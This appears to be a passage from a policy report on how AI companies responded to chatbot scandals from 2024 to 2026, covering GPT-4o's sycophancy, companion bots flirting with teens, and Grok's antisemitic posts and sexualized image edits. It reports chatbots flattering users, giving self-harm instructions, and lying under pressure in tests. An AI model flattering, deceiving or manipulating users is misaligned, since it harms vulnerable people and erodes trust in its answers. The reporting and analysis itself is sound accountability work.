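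In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its training and system prompts and to build more guardrails. In the second, it said it would also change how it decides on launches, treating behavioral problems, including those of personality and deception, as grounds for blocking a release even when the evidence was a tester's judgment and user trials looked good. It would also invite some users to try new versions early, and would publish the known limitations of even small updates.

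Outsiders can check at least one of OpenAI's promises, to test for sycophancy, and OpenAI kept it. The GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, reported results on sycophancy and described training aimed at reducing it. A test that is repeated on later models counts as step 4.

OpenAI also faced strong pressure in the other direction when it released GPT-5. It had made the new model less effusive and at first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested that the replacement was cold, and some described losing a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, though not the version it had withdrawn in April. About a week after the launch, it said it was making GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question", and that its tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

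This change partly reversed the chatbot's manner, but OpenAI kept the test. Before giving users what they asked for in August, it could check a measurement instead of relying on a general sense that users were pleased, as it had in April. The measurement could not show how warm a chatbot ought to be, and a company under commercial pressure might choose a test that its preferred version passes. But it did help OpenAI notice if warmth had turned back into flattery.

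### Whether sycophancy reporting spread

The flattering GPT-4o is the best of these cases for checking whether one lab's failure changed safety practices at others, because a reader can compare the labs' system cards from before and after April 2025.

| Company | Around or before April 2025 | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No launch test for sycophancy | Results in the GPT-5 system card, August 2025 |
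| Anthropic | No section on it in the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Part of the alignment assessment in the card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 |
| xAI | No comparable safety report with Grok 3, February 2025 | A sycophancy score in the Grok 4 model card, August 2025 |
| Google | No comparable change established | Described Gemini 3 as less sycophantic at its launch, November 2025 |

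Three competing labs were reporting on sycophancy within four months of the rollback, and a fourth was advertising progress on it by the end of the year. The cards show that the labs were testing for flattery, but each lab chose its own test, so the results can't be used to rank their models.

Anthropic's case shows why the dates alone prove little. Its card came out less than four weeks after the rollback, but sycophancy was one item in a broad new assessment that also covered hidden goals and attempts to manipulate users. Anthropic could hardly have designed all of that in four weeks. Its researchers had also published a study in 2023 that found sycophancy in several companies' assistants, so Anthropic had probably intended to include the subject anyway. OpenAI's embarrassment may have given the results more prominence, or made it awkward to leave them out.

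xAI had more time to react, but its model card was part of a general move toward publishing safety results, and sycophancy was an obvious thing to include by then. Google's description of Gemini 3 was a marketing claim about a quality that customers had learned to ask about, which is step 2 unless regular tests stand behind it. From late August 2025 there was also new shared pressure. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's conduct, and any lab that tightened its tests after that may have been thinking of the lawsuit.

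Even so, of the practices in these four cases, sycophancy reporting is the most likely to have spread between labs. Few people would have remarked on its absence from a system card in early 2025, but a year later it was becoming an industry norm and the omission would have stood out. The GPT-4o failure probably sped up a change that researchers at several labs already wanted.

### Local patches or quiet changes

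On a skeptical reading, these failures led to narrow fixes and little else. Microsoft wrote AI principles after Tay and was still surprised by Sydney, the Bing chatbot. Google refused for years to release chatbots on safety grounds, then released an image feature that it had to withdraw after three weeks. Both companies' failures were public when OpenAI launched a GPT-4o update that its own testers had doubts about. Each company visibly responded within days by addressing the fault that reporters had found.

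Alternatively, the lasting changes may have been in training and testing, where outsiders seldom see them. Microsoft had to tell Bing's users that chats now ended after five exchanges, but it could have improved its tests without telling anyone. When companies did describe their testing, as Microsoft did two months after Sydney and OpenAI did a week after the flattering update, they reported more than the immediate fix.

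The failures had different causes, which is further evidence of quiet change. Strangers taught Tay its slogans, Sydney emerged in long conversations, Gemini applied a rule about diversity where it did not belong, and GPT-4o learned from approval ratings. If labs had learned nothing, one might expect the same mistake to recur. But technology explains part of the difference, since later chatbots did not rewrite themselves after each conversation as Tay had. Tay's problem also returned in a milder form. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal let the public shape a chatbot's behavior, though through training over weeks rather than within hours, and OpenAI, like Microsoft before it, underestimated what the public would teach its chatbot. Dinan and colleagues had named the problem of chatbots agreeing with harmful statements in 2021, so the general danger was known four years before OpenAI's launch checks covered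 it.

There is fairly good evidence of lasting changes at the companies that failed: a document describing new tests at Microsoft, a six-month rebuild at Google and a recurring test at OpenAI. The evidence that their competitors changed in response is weak. Google might have copied its cap on Bard from Bing, and the caution after Tay had several other causes. Reporting on sycophancy is the only practice that spread to most of the leading labs.

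Sycophancy testing may have spread because OpenAI published a specific cause of the model's flattery within a week, researchers had been measuring sycophancy for years, and labs could add the test without removing a feature. Learning from Gemini's pictures would have required a decision about contested values, and learning from Tay in 2016 meant staying out of a market. Four cases can't establish which of these conditions mattered most. But within a few months, ChatGPT's success did more to change how Google and Meta weighed the risks of releasing a chatbot than Microsoft's failure with Tay had done in six years.

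## Case histories: self-harm, teenagers and companion chatbots

Sycophancy testing spread after one company's failure. In contrast, three companies had scandals over chatbots that flirted with teenagers or handled talk of suicide badly. Character.AI's came in October 2024, and Meta's and OpenAI's followed in August 2025. For the ten months in between, the problem still looked like one company's, so that period gives some idea of what other firms do before courts and regulators turn to the whole industry.

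Many of these products are companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Character.AI specializes in them, and Meta offers AI characters on Instagram and its other apps. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but some people use it as a companion.

### The lawsuit against Character.AI, October 2024

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October, alleging that he had spent months in an emotional and sexual relationship with one of its chatbots. According to Common Sense Media (2024), a nonprofit that advises parents on technology, the lawsuit's central claim was that the company and its founders had knowingly designed and marketed a predatory chatbot to children.

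Character.AI published its condolences on October 23 and linked to a list of new safety features. According to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*, one of them responded to words related to suicide by pointing the user to a crisis line.

Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024 over its chatbots' treatment of a 17-year-old and an 11-year-old. They alleged that the chatbots had given instructions for self-harm and hinted that one child might be justified in killing his parents, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). That month, the company introduced a separate model for teenagers, which CBS News' *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users* described as giving them a different experience from adults.

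Within two months, Character.AI had gone from a patch to a lasting division of its product by age. But teenagers could still hold open-ended conversations with its characters, which were the subject of both lawsuits. The new filters were also incomplete. In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a chatbot modeled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that had logged more than 3,000 conversations. Nolan (2025) recounts in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the chatbot kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child. Character.AI later removed the chatbot.

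### Ten months at the other companies

Google had the closest ties to Character.AI, whose founders were former Google engineers and had returned to Google in August 2024 under a licensing agreement. According to The News International, a Google spokesperson said that the two companies were entirely separate and that Google developed its own AI products cautiously. This distancing is step 2 on the five-step scale. In May 2025 Google announced that it was opening Gemini to children under 13, with supervision through accounts their parents manage.

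Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which gave outsiders a rare view of what a company allowed. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carries the Reuters report of August 14, describes a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots, and it allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

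Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages on flirting with children only after Reuters asked about them in early August, so they stayed in force for more than nine months after Garcia sued another company over much the same conduct. Meta had also received more direct warnings. The *Wall Street Journal* had already reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with teenagers, and Senator Edward Markey had written to Meta's chief executive about chatbots in September 2023, as he later noted in *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*.

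The document also shows that Meta had not quietly corrected these passages earlier. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the passages were erroneous and contradicted Meta's actual policies, which prohibited sexual content involving minors. Even if that is true, Meta either did not look for the contradiction after the Character.AI lawsuit or looked and missed it.

xAI moved in the opposite direction, giving Grok flirtatious companion characters in July 2025. Anthropic already restricted its Claude app to adults and announced no change in response to Garcia's lawsuit.

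OpenAI is harder to place. It had trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm and to steer people toward help. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published that September, OpenAI wrote that it had begun building tools for families "earlier this year" and had also begun convening a council of experts on young people and mental health. So some of the work fell within the ten months. OpenAI didn't name Character.AI as a reason, and by late April it had its own problem with GPT-4o flattering users. It may still have learned something from the lawsuit, but parents had no controls until the end of September.

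### August to November 2025

Within two weeks in August, a scandal about Meta became a demand on the whole industry.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Companies concerned |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Reuters reports on Meta's chatbot rules | Meta |
| August 15 | Senator Josh Hawley demands Meta's records | Meta |
| August 25 | 44 state attorneys general write to AI companies | 13 recipients, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI |
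| August 26 | Adam Raine's parents sue over his death | OpenAI |
| September 11 | The Federal Trade Commission orders companies to supply information | Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI |
| October 13 | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots | Every company that offers one in the state |
| October 28 | Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal announce a bill to ban chatbots for young users | Every chatbot company it covers |

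Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, wrote only to Meta, but the attorneys general also wrote to other companies. Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) gives Meta's document as the main reason for their letter, yet the recipients included Apple, Microsoft and Perplexity, which had no part in writing the document. The letter ended with a threat: "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." These officials, who can sue, extended one firm's failure to others, as ordinary people did in the experiments on blame.

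The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children, make money from users' engagement, and approve new characters (FTC, 2025). It issued the orders under its power to conduct studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose, so it was not accusing the companies of anything. But a company that had never tested its chatbots' effects on children would have to tell the regulator.

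California's law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes customer-service bots, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a company may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referrals to a crisis service, and the company must publish details of it. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also:

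- disclose that the user is talking to an AI,
- remind the user at least every three hours to take a break,
- take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and sexual encouragement.

Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

### What the three companies changed

OpenAI responded on the day the Raines sued, according to a CNBC story reposted by Newsio. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update but that recent cases had made it important to do so sooner. It also acknowledged that parts of its safety training could degrade in long conversations, so ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide but give an answer that violated its safeguards after many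 more messages.

That weakness was foreseeable, because a similar problem had been public for two and a half years. In February 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations with Bing's chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, because long ones confused it. Bing's hostility toward a reporter was a different fault from failing someone in distress, but tests made up of short exchanges could miss either one.

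On September 2, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month, and it introduced them at the end of September. Parents could link their account to that of a child aged 13 or over, turn off features such as memory, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable and be notified if the system detected that the child was in acute distress. OpenAI also planned to send some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which spend longer working through the context before answering. In OpenAI's tests, those models followed safety guidelines more consistently.

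Because parental controls protect only children whose parents use them, OpenAI announced on September 16 that it was building a system to estimate users' ages. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that the company would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. ChatGPT would not flirt with them or discuss suicide with them, even for fiction. If a minor expressed suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent.

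Meta trained its chatbots to stop discussing self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and romance with teenagers, and it limited teenagers to characters focused on education and creativity. Its spokesperson Stephanie Otway called these "interim changes" and admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025). In October, Mosseri and Wang announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) that parents would be able to block individual characters or all of them and see which topics their children discussed. Meta planned to start offering these controls in early 2026.

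Character.AI went furthest, announcing on October 29 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. Until then they would be limited to two hours a day, and the limit would shrink as the date approached. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the number of affected users at roughly two million, about 10 percent of the company's 20 million. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, including how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". It thereby conceded that better filters, its main remedy a year earlier, might not solve the problem.

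Character.AI's chief executive hoped that the ban would raise standards at other companies, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* (2025). Meta also closed its characters to teenagers three months later but gave a different reason, while OpenAI eventually built a version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

### Age checks, new laws and eight lawsuits in 2026

The practice that did spread was identifying minors who had not said they were under 18. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on January 20, 2026. Adults wrongly treated as minors can restore full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company. In December 2025, Anthropic had announced that it was developing software to detect subtler signs in a conversation that a Claude user was under 18. Meta already used age-estimating technology to find teenagers who claimed to be adults, and Character.AI had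 announced an age-checking system along with its ban. With four companies using or preparing to use age detection, it was close to becoming an industry norm.

Each company treated the minors it found differently. Anthropic excludes them. On January 23, 2026, Meta announced it would pause their access to AI characters worldwide while it built a new version, but it let them keep using its general assistant. OpenAI changed how ChatGPT behaves toward them, under written principles for users under 18 that it had previewed with the American Psychological Association. The stricter rules it introduced with its teen version in August 2026 prohibit ChatGPT from using romantic language with minors, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings.

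Those rules overlap with a new Washington State law that prohibits chatbots from building romantic bonds with minors, among other "manipulative engagement techniques" (quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*). Washington's law and a similar one in Oregon take effect on January 1, 2027, and both build on California's, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. OpenAI attributed its rules to developmental science and expert advice, but with users in every state, it also had good reason to prepare for those laws. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* lists eleven states that had enacted laws on companion chatbots by mid-2026, and state legislators had copied one another more openly than the companies had.

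On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June. The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties. Some of their demands would also restrict the development of self-improving AI.

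The attorneys general warned 13 recipients in 2025, but these eight sued only OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its protections for young users led the industry and that many competing products had nothing comparable. OpenAI also called for policies that would cover every AI company. A firm that has already paid for safeguards, and that the states have singled out, gains if its competitors must pay for them too. Chemical companies had a similar interest in binding their competitors after Bhopal.

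### Shared pressure or each firm's own failure

The dates appear to fit best with the explanation that safeguards spread when the companies came under shared pressure. In the 295 days from Character.AI's statement of October 23, 2024, to the Reuters report, only Character.AI visibly restricted its product because of the failure. In the next 76 days, up to October 29, 2025, Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI all announced new restrictions for minors.

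But each company's own failure probably prompted its first response, judging by the order of events within those 76 days. Meta deleted its worst passages when a reporter asked about them, before Hawley or the attorneys general had written. OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued. The attorneys general had sent their letter only the day before, and the Federal Trade Commission issued its orders nine days after OpenAI had set a deadline for the controls. Shared pressure may then have led the companies to keep adding restrictions after the initial news coverage.

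| Situation | Example | Visible response |
|---|---|---|
| Another firm's failure only | Meta, October 2024 to July 2025 | None, and its permissive rules stayed in force |
| Own failure, little shared pressure | Character.AI, late 2024 | Crisis-line referrals and a separate model for teenagers |
| Shared pressure, no comparable scandal of its own | Anthropic, from August 2025 | Work on detecting under-age users |
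| Own failure and shared pressure | Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, from August 2025 | Parental controls, age checks and restricted access |

Character.AI is the most useful case because it appears twice. In 2024, it added filters and a teen model in response to its own failure. It removed the main activity of two million users only after regulators had started asking questions, and it cited those questions as a reason. By then, more families had sued and journalists had found more disturbing chatbots, so the company was also responding to a longer record of its own failures.

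Anthropic's row matters most for separating the two explanations, but it gives little evidence. The company already excluded minors, so detecting them meant enforcing an existing rule, which is easier than redesigning a product. A stronger test would compare Apple's, Microsoft's and Perplexity's products before and after August 2025, because those companies received the same letter but had no comparable scandal.

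The first failure may also have caused some of the pressure. Garcia publicly supported California's bill, which legislators were already considering in the spring of 2025, months before the Reuters report. If her son's death helped to produce a law that bound other companies in 2026, then Character.AI's failure affected them, but through a legislature and after more than a year. The events of August did not strengthen every part of that bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* describes an earlier version that would have made chatbots remind all users every three hours that they were not talking to a human. The final law requires those reminders only for users the company knows to be minors.

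Legal pressure over children's safety online was growing anyway. Forty-two attorneys general took part in litigation against Meta over social media in 2023, and the August 2025 letter conceded that officials had acted too slowly on that subject. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the October lawsuits came after an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. Lawyers and officials with that experience would probably have turned to chatbots eventually, even without these deaths.

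Some safeguards also had other origins. OpenAI said it had started on family tools earlier in 2025. That is plausible, since it delivered working controls within five weeks of the lawsuit, but the claim was convenient for a company that had just been sued. The lawsuit may have sped up the announcement more than it changed OpenAI's plans. Age prediction also had a commercial use. Profit's *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, notes that OpenAI was preparing to allow adult content. To do that, the company needed a way to tell adults from children.

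Meta's pause is just as hard to attribute. The company said that new parental controls would apply to a new version of the characters, so teenagers would wait for that version. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026) points out that Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles the following week over its apps' harms to children. Both the product change and the trial could have been reasons for the pause.

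### Late, generic or easy to evade

Critics say the companies acted only after children were harmed. Markey said Meta's failure to revise its rules before they became public showed that the company had no regard for children's safety. Meta replied that the passages had never reflected its policies, but that is hard to reconcile with the list of departments that had approved them. Before the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI had introduced safeguards, including crisis-line referrals and training its models not to give self-harm instructions. But it admitted that these worked less reliably in long conversations, which are common among people who treat a chatbot as a companion.

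Critics also objected that some measures changed little. Parents can block Meta's characters but not its AI assistant, as Fortune (2025) noted. Meta says the assistant offers useful information and has protections suited to teenagers by default. The company had said those protections were inspired by film ratings for ages 13 and over, which suggested a familiar outside standard. In April 2026, Meta was still applying that standard itself, and after an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, the trade body behind US film ratings, it added a note that the association was not rating or endorsing anything on Instagram.

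Age limits are also easy to evade if a company believes whatever age a user enters. Companies can instead estimate age from behavior, but they will mistake some adults for minors and some minors for adults. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) conceded that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age, and promised to treat users as minors when in doubt. Adults may therefore have to prove their age. Altman called asking for identification a privacy compromise but thought it worthwhile.

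Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing Character.AI, called its ban a "good first step" but told Fortune that the company had not explained how it would verify ages or protect users' privacy. She also worried about young people suddenly losing a character they had come to depend on emotionally. Character.AI had planned to reduce access gradually over four weeks and to offer a new product where teenagers could make videos and stories. These measures soften the loss of access but don't replace a relationship that a teenager may have relied on for months.

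Jain objected more broadly that the ban left in place the design features that make people, including adults, dependent on chatbots. OpenAI's own figures support her concern about adults. Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week send messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania. One journalist calculated that this was 560,000 people. These signs don't mean that ChatGPT caused the illness. OpenAI had updated its default model that week, for adults as well as minors, to calm such conversations and direct people to help. Most of the other new safeguards, and most of California's specific duties, protect only minors.

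The California law's duties toward minors apply only when a company knows a user's age. A company that never tries to estimate ages could argue that it did not know, while a competitor with a good age-detection system takes on more obligations. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Outsiders will then be able to compare companies' totals, though a high number could mean that a chatbot detects distress well, that many of its users are in distress, or that it has more users.

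## Case histories: Grok's abusive posts and sexualized images

Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI all had scandals over young users, but no other leading lab matched the scale of the two scandals that Musk's company xAI had within six months. Its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, and the following winter it edited photographs to undress women and children at strangers' request. Employees of competing labs publicly criticized xAI after the first scandal. After the second, the European Union (EU) passed a ban that applies to every company offering AI systems there.

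### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Grok answers users publicly on X, formerly Twitter, which xAI also owns. On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. Four days later, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) states that Grok repeated a trope common among neo-Nazis more than 100 times in an hour.

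xAI began deleting the posts that day and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). It also suspended Grok's posting. At the end of the week it apologized and blamed an update containing "deprecated code", which had made Grok susceptible to what X users were posting, extremist views included (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic violent content* adds that the update ran for 16 hours and that xAI said the underlying model was not at fault. The company removed the code and promised to publish the new system prompt. Tay had picked up its slogans from users of the same network nine years earlier, so xAI had a well-known precedent for this weakness.

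Some observers doubted that a few instructions could explain Grok's abusive posts. Willison quoted Ian Bicking's objection that nobody could push other companies' models into Nazism by adjusting a system prompt. If Bicking was right, the other labs had little to fix and could reasonably treat the episode as xAI's problem.

### Grok 4 arrives without a system card

xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, on July 9, the day after the posts. Musk's team never mentioned them in an hour-long demonstration, as Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025) pointed out. The new model soon had a related fault. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its name. xAI changed the prompts again.

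xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) traces the expectation that labs will publish such cards to two sets of promises. At the White House in July 2023, several labs agreed to publish reports on all major releases more powerful than existing models. xAI did not join them, but at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it signed commitments to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments.

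Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor, but he called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* that Barak named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek as labs that usually publish system cards. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the Grok launch "reckless" and a break with "industry best practices followed by other major AI labs".

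Both researchers appealed to an industry norm that the labs followed unevenly. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that spring without a system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model, and Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety report. Marks conceded that both companies "have issues" but said they at least tested their models before release and documented something. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results, so outsiders could not tell how good the tests were.

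A system card would probably not have prevented the antisemitic posts. xAI said they came from an update to the bot on X, and a lab writes a card when it releases a model. The critics concentrated on the card because companies had promised to publish one, but had no similar agreement on how a chatbot should handle abusive posts that it reads. The criticism also made the critics' employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, look good, so it was partly an example of distancing. But those companies would now look worse if they skipped a card themselves.

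### What xAI published afterward

On August 20, six weeks after the launch, xAI published a model card for Grok 4 and a framework for managing risk. According to the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the model answered almost none of the harmful requests in the company's main test, but it contradicted its own beliefs in 43 percent of cases when pressed to lie. The card reports no test for hateful posts like those in July. The closest is a test of political bias, in which another AI compares how Grok answers mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse.

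xAI did not say that its critics had prompted the documents, and it had other reasons to publish them. It had released a draft framework in February 2025 and then missed its own deadline of May 10 for the final version, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. On July 31, it announced that it would sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI (Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025)). Signatories of that code must publish a safety framework and follow it. The card also notes that its results cover versions of Grok 4 available to customers "including in the EU". Customers had doubts of their own: Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a page in its catalog of models for business customers, warns that the company's tests found the model less aligned than others it offered.

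The framework would therefore probably have appeared without the criticism. The criticism is more likely to have influenced the card, because critics had asked for exactly that document and xAI had published nothing comparable with Grok 3. But the European code alone could have led xAI to publish the card, so at most, the criticism may have hastened it.

The framework also contains direct evidence that a failure at OpenAI influenced xAI's policy. xAI (2025) cites OpenAI's post about GPT-4o's flattery to explain why it tests Grok for sycophancy, and it adopts a test that Anthropic's researchers had introduced. xAI published this explanation within four months of the GPT-4o rollback. It might have included the test anyway, but the citation is stronger evidence of influence than the dates alone.

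xAI was less consistent in applying its framework. It had set a limit for releasing a model: a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on the test of lying under pressure. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9 percent. The company argued that few people would use it as a general assistant, but *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical essay, points out that the rule contained no such exception. The essay also reports that Grok 4 still answered a direct request for instructions on making the nerve agent sarin in the week after xAI claimed to have safeguards, then stopped. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, notes that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit at 49 percent.

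xAI began publishing model cards routinely, with cards for Grok 4 Fast in September 2025, Grok 4.1 in November and Grok 4.20 in April 2026. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reuses the refusal test from the Grok 4 card. This record puts xAI on step 4 of the scale for publishing cards, regardless of their contents.

### Counting the sexualized images

On December 30, 2025, xAI updated its framework to comply with a new California law on catastrophic risks from AI. As in August, xAI (2025) presented Grok's public account on X as a safety advantage, saying the company could watch people use the model and respond quickly to risks. X users were already asking Grok to undress people in photographs. On December 31, Musk posted a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests rose sharply.

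Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, according to the *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The investigation includes the newspaper's own estimate of how many were sexualized and another by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gives a third measure.

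| Who counted | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 525,000, sorted by two AI models and partly checked by hand | At least 41% sexualized images of women, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 | About 65% sexualized images of men, women or children, or 3 million |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire (no total given) |

The newspaper's figure is lower partly because it covers only women. CCDH's figure includes images of people in swimwear, and the organization did not assess whether the people shown had consented to the images (Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*). So 3 million is an estimate of sexualized images, not of victims or of images made without consent.

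CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the total number of images over the 11 days as 4.6 million, so the estimate for children is

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000.

A count of 101 in a random sample could easily be 20 higher or lower by chance, so the estimated total runs from roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images, before allowing for mistakes in judging someone's age from a picture. Even the low end would be a major failure of a safeguard xAI had already documented. In its Grok 4 model card, xAI listed child sexual abuse material among the requests its filters rejected, although it reported no tests of image editing.

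There had been other warnings. Çelebi's May 2025 article mentions a report that Grok would undress women in photographs. In August xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content. The EU's Digital Services Act also required X, as a very large platform, to assess the risks of its services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok as a risk. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

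### Two weeks of patches

X first put the responsibility on users. A spokesperson said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour*). On January 8, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On January 14, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

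In the meantime, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and France had opened an investigation. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on January 5, set a deadline of January 9 and then opened a formal investigation, according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. California's attorney general also opened an investigation, and X announced its broader restriction shortly afterward, according to Andrews's *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban*. The order of events suggests that official pressure affected xAI more than the first days of bad publicity did.

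The restrictions were narrow even then. Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. xAI had first closed the channel where the results were public, and Grok's app and website continued to make sexual content in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform.

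### How the ban entered the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on November 19, 2025, about six weeks before the images flooded X. This package of amendments was meant to simplify the AI Act and delay some of its duties. In March 2026, members of the European Parliament added a ban on "nudifier" systems, which create sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent (European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on the package in May. It took effect on July 27, and the ban has applied since December 2.

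Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reported that the agreement followed global outrage over Grok. Supporters of a ban were also lucky in their timing, because they could attach it to a bill that was already moving quickly and that companies wanted because it delayed AI Act rules. Without that bill, the same outrage might have taken years to produce a European law.

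*Ten Ways Policymakers Should Respond to the Grok Bikini Fiasco* (2026), from the Washington technology policy institute ITIF, notes that undressing services had operated for years before the Grok scandal. Britain had passed a law in 2025 against creating or requesting intimate images without consent, and its government sped up further measures after the scandal. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new ban, since the Digital Services Act already required X to deal with such risks. As of December 3, 2026, the Commission had not reached a decision in its investigation of X under that act.

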